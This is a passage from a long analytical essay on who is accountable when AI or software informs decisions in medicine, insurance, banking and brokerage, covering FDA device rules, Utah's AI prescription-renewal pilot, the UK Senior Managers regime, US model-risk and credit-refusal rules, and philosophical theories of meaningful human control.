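American device law addresses a question about control that negligence law mostly leaves out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. One condition of the exemption, the nearest thing in medicine to a control threshold, is that clinicians can check the advice for themselves.

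The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians use and understand, such as test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgment.
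4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA recommends that, to satisfy the fourth criterion, the developer state which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the doctor information about the individual patient, including whether any expected information was missing.

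The FDA's examples show how demanding this is. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies. It qualifies because the doctor can read the full reports of the studies and see which of them most closely match her patient. A second program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way and shows the doctor what it took from the patient's record. It doesn't qualify because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. A third, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, suggests what to do after a mammogram. It doesn't qualify either, partly because the doctor cannot see which factors most influenced the recommendation.

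The doctor also needs time. The FDA defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and notes that urgency makes it worse. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, no matter how well the developer documents it. National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance explicitly adds the level of automation to the factors the agency will consider.

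The FDA has become more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software does not strictly meet the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees one option has nothing to compare it with, because the software has already filtered out the alternatives. This seems to be a weakness in a test meant to protect independent judgment.

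The independent-review test differs from an authorship threshold in two ways. First, it applies to the software's design and intended use, not to what any doctor did with it. A doctor can approve a well-documented recommendation without reading the documentation, so trials of clinicians using AI are a better guide to whether review works in practice. Second, a picture that falls below the authorship threshold has no author, but software that fails the FDA's test because doctors can't check its advice becomes a regulated device, and the agency may require evidence of its safety before anyone can sell it.

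That is a sensible way to use a control threshold, but it does not determine who is liable for a mistake. A doctor can act reasonably or negligently with either a regulated device or exempt software. The guidance is not binding, but it could be useful evidence in a malpractice case, because an expert could cite the missing information as a reason why a competent doctor would have been more cautious.

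### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Doctors also answer to the state medical boards that license them, which can discipline a doctor even if no patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, to which these boards belong, published its AI policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, in April 2024. Under this policy, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be ready to explain why she followed or rejected them, and "the software recommended it" is not a sufficient reason. The policy does not bind individual boards. It resembles the rule for lawyers, except that a doctor has to defend her reasoning as well as the result.

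Health insurers make a different kind of medical decision when they decide whether to pay for treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. An insurer may use AI, but it may not replace the clinician's decision or rely only on data about groups of patients. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 also requires the clinician to exercise independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

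These laws apply only to refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims by itself. That is reasonable, because a patient rarely needs to hold someone accountable for a decision to pay. But a law that requires a clinician to decide is hard to enforce if no one can tell whether she did. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and a denial, like the signature on a brief, does not show how much thought went into it.

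This difficulty is central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The program compared each patient with earlier ones. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that physicians make the coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

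The families' best-known figure is that patients who appealed got more than 90 per cent of the denials reversed. This doesn't establish the program's error rate, although the families present it that way, because by their own account only a tiny fraction of patients appeal, and these patients probably have the strongest cases. The complaint also alleges that staff had a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted, which is more relevant to who decided. If that is true, a doctor could have been officially free to disagree but had very little room to do so in practice.

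In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, and the judge did not rule on whether they had. A malpractice court would ask whether a competent doctor would have ended the patient's care. The court in *Lokken* has to consider whether a doctor made the decision at all, which is closer to a question of authorship and matters only because the company had promised that a doctor would make it.

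### Prescription renewals without a doctor in each decision

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Patients confirm their identity, photograph the old label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The system then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs.

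The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces doctors' review of renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review it afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) describes the first phase as 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would keep doctors involved for much longer. According to the office's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal about three months after the launch.

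The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic had claimed in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both may be right, since the board was describing what doctors should do and Doctronic what many of them do. The standard of care could be based on either, and a system that only matched the habits of busy doctors would not meet the higher standard. The state refused to suspend the pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", but physicians were reviewing every refill at that stage, so the finding is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone.

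The published results don't settle this either. Doctronic has advertised that its system agrees with clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time, but according to its proposal to the state, that figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

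Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Under the Utah agreement, a prescription still carries a doctor's name, but the state has promised not to discipline a doctor who had no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in the renewal was to be the named prescriber. Presumably the state made this promise because no doctor would otherwise lend her name to decisions she never sees. Doctronic's proposal cites the Federation's 2024 policy as support, although that policy holds the physician responsible. The promise would not obviously cover a doctor who reviews a renewal, because she does more than lend her name.

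The promise binds only the licensing authority. Under the agreement, patients can still seek any remedy the law allows, and Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state offices that signed the agreement. Liability therefore falls mainly on the company, which carries malpractice insurance for the AI. Fortune reports Doctronic's view that the policy holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But only a court or a legislature can decide what standard applies, and Mello thinks it is unclear whether the company will have the same responsibility as a doctor.

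A patient may also find the company hard to sue. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, who read Doctronic's terms of service. The terms deny that the service creates a physician-patient relationship, limit damages, and require individual arbitration of disputes. Denying the relationship makes it harder to establish a duty of care, the first element of a negligence claim, because a doctor's duty normally comes from that relationship. A court might find a duty anyway, since the company invites patients to rely on its judgment about their medicines. The patient would then need evidence of what went wrong. Doctronic has promised to log every step of each decision, but the state has excused it from the usual requirement to keep medical records and give patients access to them.

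Breach would be the next problem. Patients need blood tests to take some of the medicines safely, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Doctronic's system asks patients whether they have had these tests, but Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public materials showing that it can access the results. If a competent doctor would have checked the results before renewing the prescription, a patient could argue that the company's design of the system fell below the standard. She would not need to identify a person who made the mistake in her case.

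Federal law adds further uncertainty. A system that renews prescriptions by itself cannot meet the FDA's independent-review test, because no clinician reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. Utah cannot waive federal law, and its agreement does not try to. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the pilot reaches its last phase on these terms, most renewals will have neither a doctor's review nor the federal scrutiny that is supposed to replace it. By October, Utah's pilots also included three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

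## Financial firms name the accountable person in advance

Utah promised doctors that they would not face discipline merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they never saw. British financial regulators take almost the opposite approach. They require banks and most other regulated firms to tell them in advance which senior manager will answer for which part of the business. A manager remains answerable for her part even if software makes all the decisions in it.

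These rules form the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators struggled to hold any executive responsible. Two bodies enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, makes sure banks and insurers are financially sound.

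### What the regulator has to prove

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the activities she is in charge of. A bank must also map how these responsibilities fit together, so that no activity lacks an owner. Every year, the firm itself must certify that certain staff below the senior managers, including anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm, are fit for their jobs.

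Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. In 2013 Parliament passed a rule that would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped it before it took effect. Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case* (2023) describes a separate conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules.

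The FCA compares the senior manager's steps with those a competent manager would have taken in the same job at the time, without hindsight. This is close to the standard of care for doctors, but it applies to running a department rather than treating a patient. A manager who fails can face a fine or a ban from the industry. Customers who lost money have to claim it from the firm.

### A lending model that the manager never touched

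Suppose a bank buys an AI system that approves personal loans. After an update, the system starts counting transfers between customers' own accounts as income, and it approves loans for people who cannot afford to repay them. The head of consumer lending has never opened the software and could not explain how it works.

If lending was in her statement of responsibilities, her distance from the software is no defence. The regulator would first show that the bank broke the rules on checking whether borrowers can afford their loans. It would then look at how she ran the department, including whether anyone tested the update before it went live, whether she received figures on missed repayments and asked about them when they rose, and whether her staff could have switched the system off. She would probably be liable if new borrowers had been defaulting at twice the usual rate for three months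 and she had asked no questions, but probably not if the bank had tested the update properly and caught the fault within days. Even then, the bank might still owe its customers compensation.

The duty also depends on whether the bank broke a rule. A lender can reject a creditworthy borrower without breaking one, and then no senior manager has to answer for the decision under the regime, however badly the system judged the application.

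A trading error at Citigroup shows how such an inquiry can end in a penalty for the firm. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and accidentally created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but $189 billion of it went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. He had been able to dismiss a pop-up without reading all the warnings in it. In 2024 the two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for weak controls and announced no penalty for any manager. On the contribution view, an inquiry would naturally start with the trader's typing error, but the regulators focused more on why the bank's systems had let so much of the order through.

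### The fine over TSB's computer failure

No regulator appears to have penalised a named senior manager over an AI system. The closest British case concerns an ordinary IT failure. In April 2018 TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for days or weeks. Sabis, a company in the same banking group, had built the platform and was due to run it.

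In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, in a case that would have been hard to bring in 2013. According to the Bank of England, he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing adequately, and had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much.

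The case matters for AI because many financial firms also buy their AI systems from suppliers. Abarca did not write the software or run the data centres, but he was still expected to check whether a supplier's assurances were true. A manager who accepts an AI company's word that its lending model is accurate takes a similar risk. The comparison is limited because a bank can test whether a platform handles a certain number of customers more easily than whether a model's assessments of people are sound.

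The case is also a weak precedent. The PRA relied on the conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility, and Abarca settled in return for a 30 per cent discount on the fine, so no tribunal examined what reasonable steps would have been. Such fines are rare. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes this one as the first the law firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime, although the chief executive of Barclays was fined in 2018 over an attempt to identify a whistleblower.

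People have also been punished over algorithms that they designed to break the law. Michael Coscia, who ran an American trading firm, had a programmer write software that moved prices by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. The FCA fined him in 2013, and an American jury later convicted him of fraud and of placing deceptive orders. Under *S.O.S. v. Payday*, he might not have been an author of the program, because he had not written the code. But the deception was his idea, and the court readily treated it as his crime. The senior managers regime exists for the much more common case in which nobody intended the harm.

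### What counts as a reasonable step when AI decides

Managers have had little guidance on what they must do about AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) sets out the main recommendation, that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, covering consumer protection and the level of assurance that senior managers need in order to avoid blame for harm caused by AI.

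The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the regulators rejected this in April and pointed out that their existing rules apply to AI. That is true, but it does not answer the committee's question. Everyone agreed that a senior manager must take reasonable steps. She needed to know whether, for example, she could rely on a model that nobody in the bank can fully explain.

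The FCA's Mills Review, published in July, found that the overall framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that the regime works well when AI supports a human decision, but that it may become harder to identify who was responsible, or to keep meaningful human control, as systems become more autonomous and opaque. Respondents to the review did not want new rules for AI, according to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, but it was still unclear how "reasonable steps" would apply.

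On 19 October the FCA published the guidance it had promised, *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good and poor practices it had seen in its work with firms. The guidance covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm expects supervisors to look harder at AI and advises its clients to compare each of their uses of it with the FCA's examples. A press notice published by Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarised the FCA's criticisms as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

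A manager can use the examples if her system resembles one of them, but she cannot learn from them how much assurance is enough. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in November that the findings revealed little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The FCA has since added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The page is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA also updated the October guidance on 1 December.

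A sensible standard is that the accountable manager should know what the AI system is for, how often it is wrong and about whom, and what would make her stop using it. That is much less than a doctor needs to know to defend a diagnosis. If the manager also had to understand how the model reaches its answers, hardly any bank could use deep learning. But if she only had to employ competent people to test it, she could meet her duty while understanding nothing about it herself.

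The regime may also become less detailed. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from the statute. The bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July. The law firm expected it to pass by the end of the year but was unsure how the change of prime minister would affect it.

### How American banks check their models

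American banking regulators have put more effort into working out what good checking involves. Their best-known guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It covered any method that turns data into quantitative estimates, from a credit score to a forecast of losses. Banks could go wrong by using a faulty model or by using a sound one for the wrong purpose.

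SR 11-7 asked for independent validation by people who had neither built the model nor stood to gain from its approval. They were to check the theory and data behind the model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, somebody had to find out why. Banks were also expected to validate models they bought from suppliers. The board of directors had ultimate responsibility. It approved the overall framework and delegated senior management to carry it out and report serious risks.

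The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", or criticism by informed people who can get a model changed, which it said depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, one who does not know the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose objections the sales department can ignore lacks influence. These conditions would make a useful test for anyone who is supposed to check an AI system. The official who approves sixty benefit cases in a morning may have the competence, but she has little incentive to object and perhaps no influence over the software.

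On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve sent to its supervisors in *SR 26-2* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still calls for clear accountability, independent challenge and oversight of suppliers, according to a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Like SR 11-7, it does not have the force of law.

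Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. The guidance therefore applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not to an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents, weighs them and recommends a refusal. A bank that uses such an agent must still operate safely and obey consumer law, but the regulators' most detailed advice on checking models does not cover these systems, which are the hardest to check.

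### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Guidance on models protects a bank from its own models. When a lender uses a model to turn down a borrower, she has a separate right under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The lender must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the main reasons the lender actually relied on. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

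With a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor, a lender can find the reasons by subtraction. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Imagine a lender whose pass mark is 70:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 28 | +2 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 22 | −12 |
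| Repayment history | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| Total | 60 | 71 | −11 |

A lender may tell a refused applicant that the main reason was their debts. But a machine-learning model might not assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of a debt can depend on income, the age of the account and dozens of other things. The lender then has to estimate how much each factor mattered. Different methods can rank the factors differently, so a lender may sincerely give a main reason that another method would have ranked third.

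In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, announced that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender could not use a model if its complexity prevented the lender from giving accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) prohibits lenders from ticking the nearest reason on the government's sample refusal form if the true reason is not listed. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

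The agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It was one of nearly 70 guidance documents withdrawn under new leadership, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The borrower's right comes from the act and Regulation B rather than from either circular, and neither the act nor the regulation has an exception for complicated models. But lenders have lost a clear official statement of what the law requires when they use AI, and they may have less reason to fear enforcement, since the agency has dropped most of its cases.

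Unlike the others, this duty applies to each decision separately, but it does not identify who made the decision. A letter telling a borrower that she has too much debt lets her correct a mistake in her records or pay down the debt, but it would look the same whether a loan officer or a model had refused her. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question of who makes the decision in its SCHUFA ruling, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

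### Supervisors and programmers at brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under federal supervision, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to assign every registered employee to a supervisor and to put a qualified person in charge of each type of business. The firm must also have written procedures reasonably designed to keep it within the law.

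FINRA applies this rule to AI without changing it. Its annual report of December 2025 has a separate section on generative AI and, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes, discusses AI agents for the first time. FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that it can be hard to trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms decide where a human should be involved and keep track of what agents do. Hiring a supplier does not reduce a firm's duty, because its supervision must cover all outsourced activities, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains.

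A FINRA registration rule comes close to the contribution view. Since 2017, FINRA has required anyone mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to register as a securities trader and pass an exam, just like someone who places orders by hand. Anyone who supervises that work day to day must do the same. FINRA reasoned that an algorithm's designer can break the trading rules as easily as a trader can. The rule identifies the people who shaped the trades, but it does so before anything has gone wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to play down their part. It would be harder to apply to a model that a supplier trained for thousands of customers, because the model's designers do not work for any of the firms that use it.

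### Answering for a system

Naming someone in advance avoids much of the difficulty that Matthias saw in learning machines. Investigators don't have to work out who controlled a model's output, because a senior manager accepted the job, along with its pay and risks, before the model made any decisions. It is also fairer to hold the manager accountable than a frontline caseworker, because the manager can hire more reviewers, refuse to buy a system or turn it off, which the caseworker usually cannot do.

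Some managers are named as accountable for decisions they have little power over. The chief information officer of a subsidiary may have to use whatever software the parent company has chosen, and a regulator looking for someone to blame may choose her. The regime gives her some protection, because the regulator must consider what a person in her position could have done. If she objected in writing and the board overruled her, she has probably taken reasonable steps, and the regulator should look at the board's decision instead.

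A more basic limitation is that the regime tests how a firm governed a system, not who controlled a particular decision. Two banks might use the same model, one after testing it thoroughly and the other without testing it at all, and both might wrongly refuse the same customer a loan. Only the second bank's manager is likely to be held accountable, and only if the bank broke a rule, although the customer loses the same loan at both. The regime helps her mainly by giving managers a reason to prevent such mistakes, and so few managers have been fined that it is hard to know how strong that reason is.

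Judging a manager on the steps she took also leads her to keep minutes, dashboards and signed reports. These can show that she asked about the model every month even if she understood none of the answers. The burden of proof makes this worse, because a regulator who suspects that the meetings had no substance has to prove it. Putting the burden back on managers would give them a stronger reason to learn about their systems, but it would also make them produce more paperwork and might drive careful people out of the jobs where they are most needed.

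Of the copyright tests, the United Kingdom's section 9(3) is the most similar to the senior managers regime, because both depend on who made the arrangements. But section 9(3) gives that person the copyright even if she made the arrangements carelessly, while a bank's regulator punishes a senior manager only if she made them badly.

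## Laws and theories that test whether human involvement was meaningful

On the third view of accountability, a person is accountable for a decision only as far as she could understand what the system was doing and change the result, regardless of her job title or whether she signed off on the decision. A senior manager at a bank, for example, may have to answer for loans she never saw, approved by a model she could not explain. On this view, she is accountable for how she ran the department but not for any particular loan.

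This view follows closely from the usual conditions for blame. It protects a caseworker who has to approve sixty files in a morning, whereas a signature rule would treat that caseworker like someone who had a week to check one. Its obvious drawback is that it leaves no one accountable when the people involved had no control. Its defenders therefore use it mainly to work out what an organisation must arrange before using a system, and less to excuse people after a mistake.

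### Responding to the right reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Campaigners had demanded that humans keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, and many governments agreed, but nobody had given engineers and lawmakers a detailed account of what this meant. The two philosophers argue that having a human present is not enough, because that person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, or may have so little information that they can only press a button when a light comes on.

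Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but be unable to act on it, so her process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include the machines through which people act, which gives them two conditions.

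The first condition is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system must also be able to respond correctly when the facts are different, so a good record is not enough. Suppose a program correctly sorts every photograph in a set into wolves and huskies, but does so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It fails the tracking condition because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that relied on the animal's features would meet the condition, since it would give the right answer against any background.

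Fraud software can fail in the same way. The office has a reason to stop payments to people who deceive it, but software that flags claims with a missing payslip is responding to paperwork. Although it may catch many dishonest people, it will also flag an honest woman whose employer does not issue payslips.

The reasons can come from designers, legislators or the public instead of the person using the system, so a self-driving car can be under meaningful human control even when it obeys the speed limit against its owner's wishes. Designers can also meet the condition by limiting the situations a system faces, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane. Utah's prescription pilot similarly bars the AI from handling new treatments and controlled drugs.

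### Someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example that fails the tracing requirement because no individual both understands a weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The programmers know the limits very well but do not feel responsible for how anyone uses the weapon, because they assume the commanders will decide that properly. The commanders accept responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do.

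A commander meets the condition if she knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The system also meets the tracking condition, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. Meaningful human control therefore makes the commander clearly to blame for the attack, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier act or omission. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do his job, or have someone check for him. If he neglects this and then cannot prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he did check, but an engineer had failed to do her part, responsibility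 may trace back to her.

This is a good answer to the official who avoids accountability by not reading her files. She may understand nothing about the decision when she approves it, but she chose to be in that position. The answer works less well if her employer put her in that position. Unlike the drunk driver, who could have left his car at home, she may lose her job if she refuses to approve files at the speed her office demands.

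It is also unclear what happens if someone understands a system but will not accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs, however strict their legal duties. It is more sensible to treat an official's detachment as a fault in how the organisation trained her and set up the work, because a literal reading would let her escape responsibility by feeling detached. The two philosophers mostly use the point this way, since they want tracing to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards.

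Both conditions apply to a whole system of people and machines. A hospital's software might meet them because its chief designer understands it and accepts responsibility for it, even if the doctor who clicks "accept" has no real control. Whether the doctor is accountable therefore has to be assessed separately.

### Reasons that change the work

*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) applies meaningful human control to authorship. It argues that the tracking condition is too static for creative work, because artists often discover what they want by seeing what the system produces. If tracking only meant following the first prompt, an artist who had a better idea halfway through and acted on it would seem to have lost control of the work.

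Cao proposes a replacement called dynamic-reflexive tracking, with four conditions:

1. **Reason formation over time.** The artist's reasons can form and change as the work develops.
2. **Reflective uptake.** She evaluates these changes and accepts or rejects them, instead of passively absorbing what the system suggests. She need not put her reasons into words, and a consistent sense that something is wrong can be enough.
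3. **Trajectory efficacy.** Changes in her reasons alter her later choices and the direction of the work.
4. **Contestability and redirection.** She can reject an output in a way that affects what follows, and can set off in a direction that the system has not offered.

There must also be an identifiable person who understands what the AI did and can answer for the main choices. This requirement is a minimal version of tracing.

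For Cao, control depends on whether the user has handed over the judgment or only the execution. Someone who leaves all the drawing to the AI can still be in control if she keeps judging the work and changing its direction. But Cao considers asking for a cat in boots and getting one a very poor form of tracking, even if the user then tries more prompts and picks from dozens of candidates, because the system's default style may have already determined what she can easily choose.

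Cao's standard might treat Jason Allen better than the U.S. Copyright Office did, because it considers whether his reasons for rejecting one image shaped the next. But Allen would have to reveal his prompts to show that they did.

People can invent reasons afterwards. An artist who is pleased with a lucky result may say she intended it. Under Cao's third condition, therefore, a reason counts only if it made a practical difference while the artist was working. If she claims to care deeply about a principle, but giving it up would not have changed anything she did, it was not part of her control over the work.

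This condition is also useful for decisions because it addresses the official who studies the file after a complaint and then explains the decision fluently. Suppose the official says she stopped a woman's payments because a missing payslip suggested concealment. An investigator could check how she treated other claimants the software flagged for the same reason. If she cleared the claimants who had a good explanation, the reason she gives probably guided her. If she approved every flag regardless, she is defending the software's decision as her own.

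An official can pass this test even if she agrees with the software in all sixty cases. She is still in control if she would have refused had the evidence been different. One file will rarely show whether she would have, but a few hundred might.

The first condition is harder to apply to benefits decisions. An artist can discover new aims as she works, but an official who developed new grounds for stopping payments partway through a case would probably be exceeding her powers. Benefits decisions should respond to the reasons the law allows, so the older idea of tracking suits them better.

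Cao's framework is meant to protect creative agency and the attribution of works. Cao says that accountability is not its core purpose, so using it to decide whom to blame extends the theory. Cao also does not offer it as a legal test of copyright or a scale for measuring control. Researchers would first have to find measurable signs of control, perhaps in version histories and rejected outputs. The paper includes questions for creators to ask themselves, such as what kind of output they would reject even if it looked impressive. But Cao warns that an articulate person could answer them well without having controlled anything, so an investigator would need better evidence than a creator's own answers.

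### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, supports the general approach but finds important parts of it undeveloped, including what it means to "understand" a system. Knowing how the system usually behaves might be enough, or a person might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. The definition is deliberately open so that the theory can apply to anything from cars to medical software, but an employer could exploit this by counting a short training course as "understanding".

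The architect Eyal Weizman lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official handling his case did not know why the algorithm had flagged him, and wanted 15 years of his travel history to find out. The official presumably understood what a flag meant and how to respond to one, but could not judge whether this one was right.

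Kozlovski also discusses Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects a candidate named April on the recommendation of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is fair and cannot see how it reached its recommendation. He does not deserve blame for discriminating because he does not know he is doing it. He also cannot explain why the system ranked April low, and its bias does not reflect his values. On the control view, Herbert bears little responsibility for the decision, although he had the final say and April suffered discrimination.

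Kozlovski's main argument is that Herbert often could not regain control just by learning the system's reasons, because reasons can leave a choice open. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. More information may not help, because there may be no common scale for comparing them.

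Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, citing the first patient's age. If there were also strong reasons to choose the second patient, the doctor cannot say why age outweighed them. She might also hesitate to challenge the recommendation, since it is not unreasonable. A system designed to track reasons has a similar problem, because its designers must give each reason a weight, and these weights may imply more precision than the moral question has.

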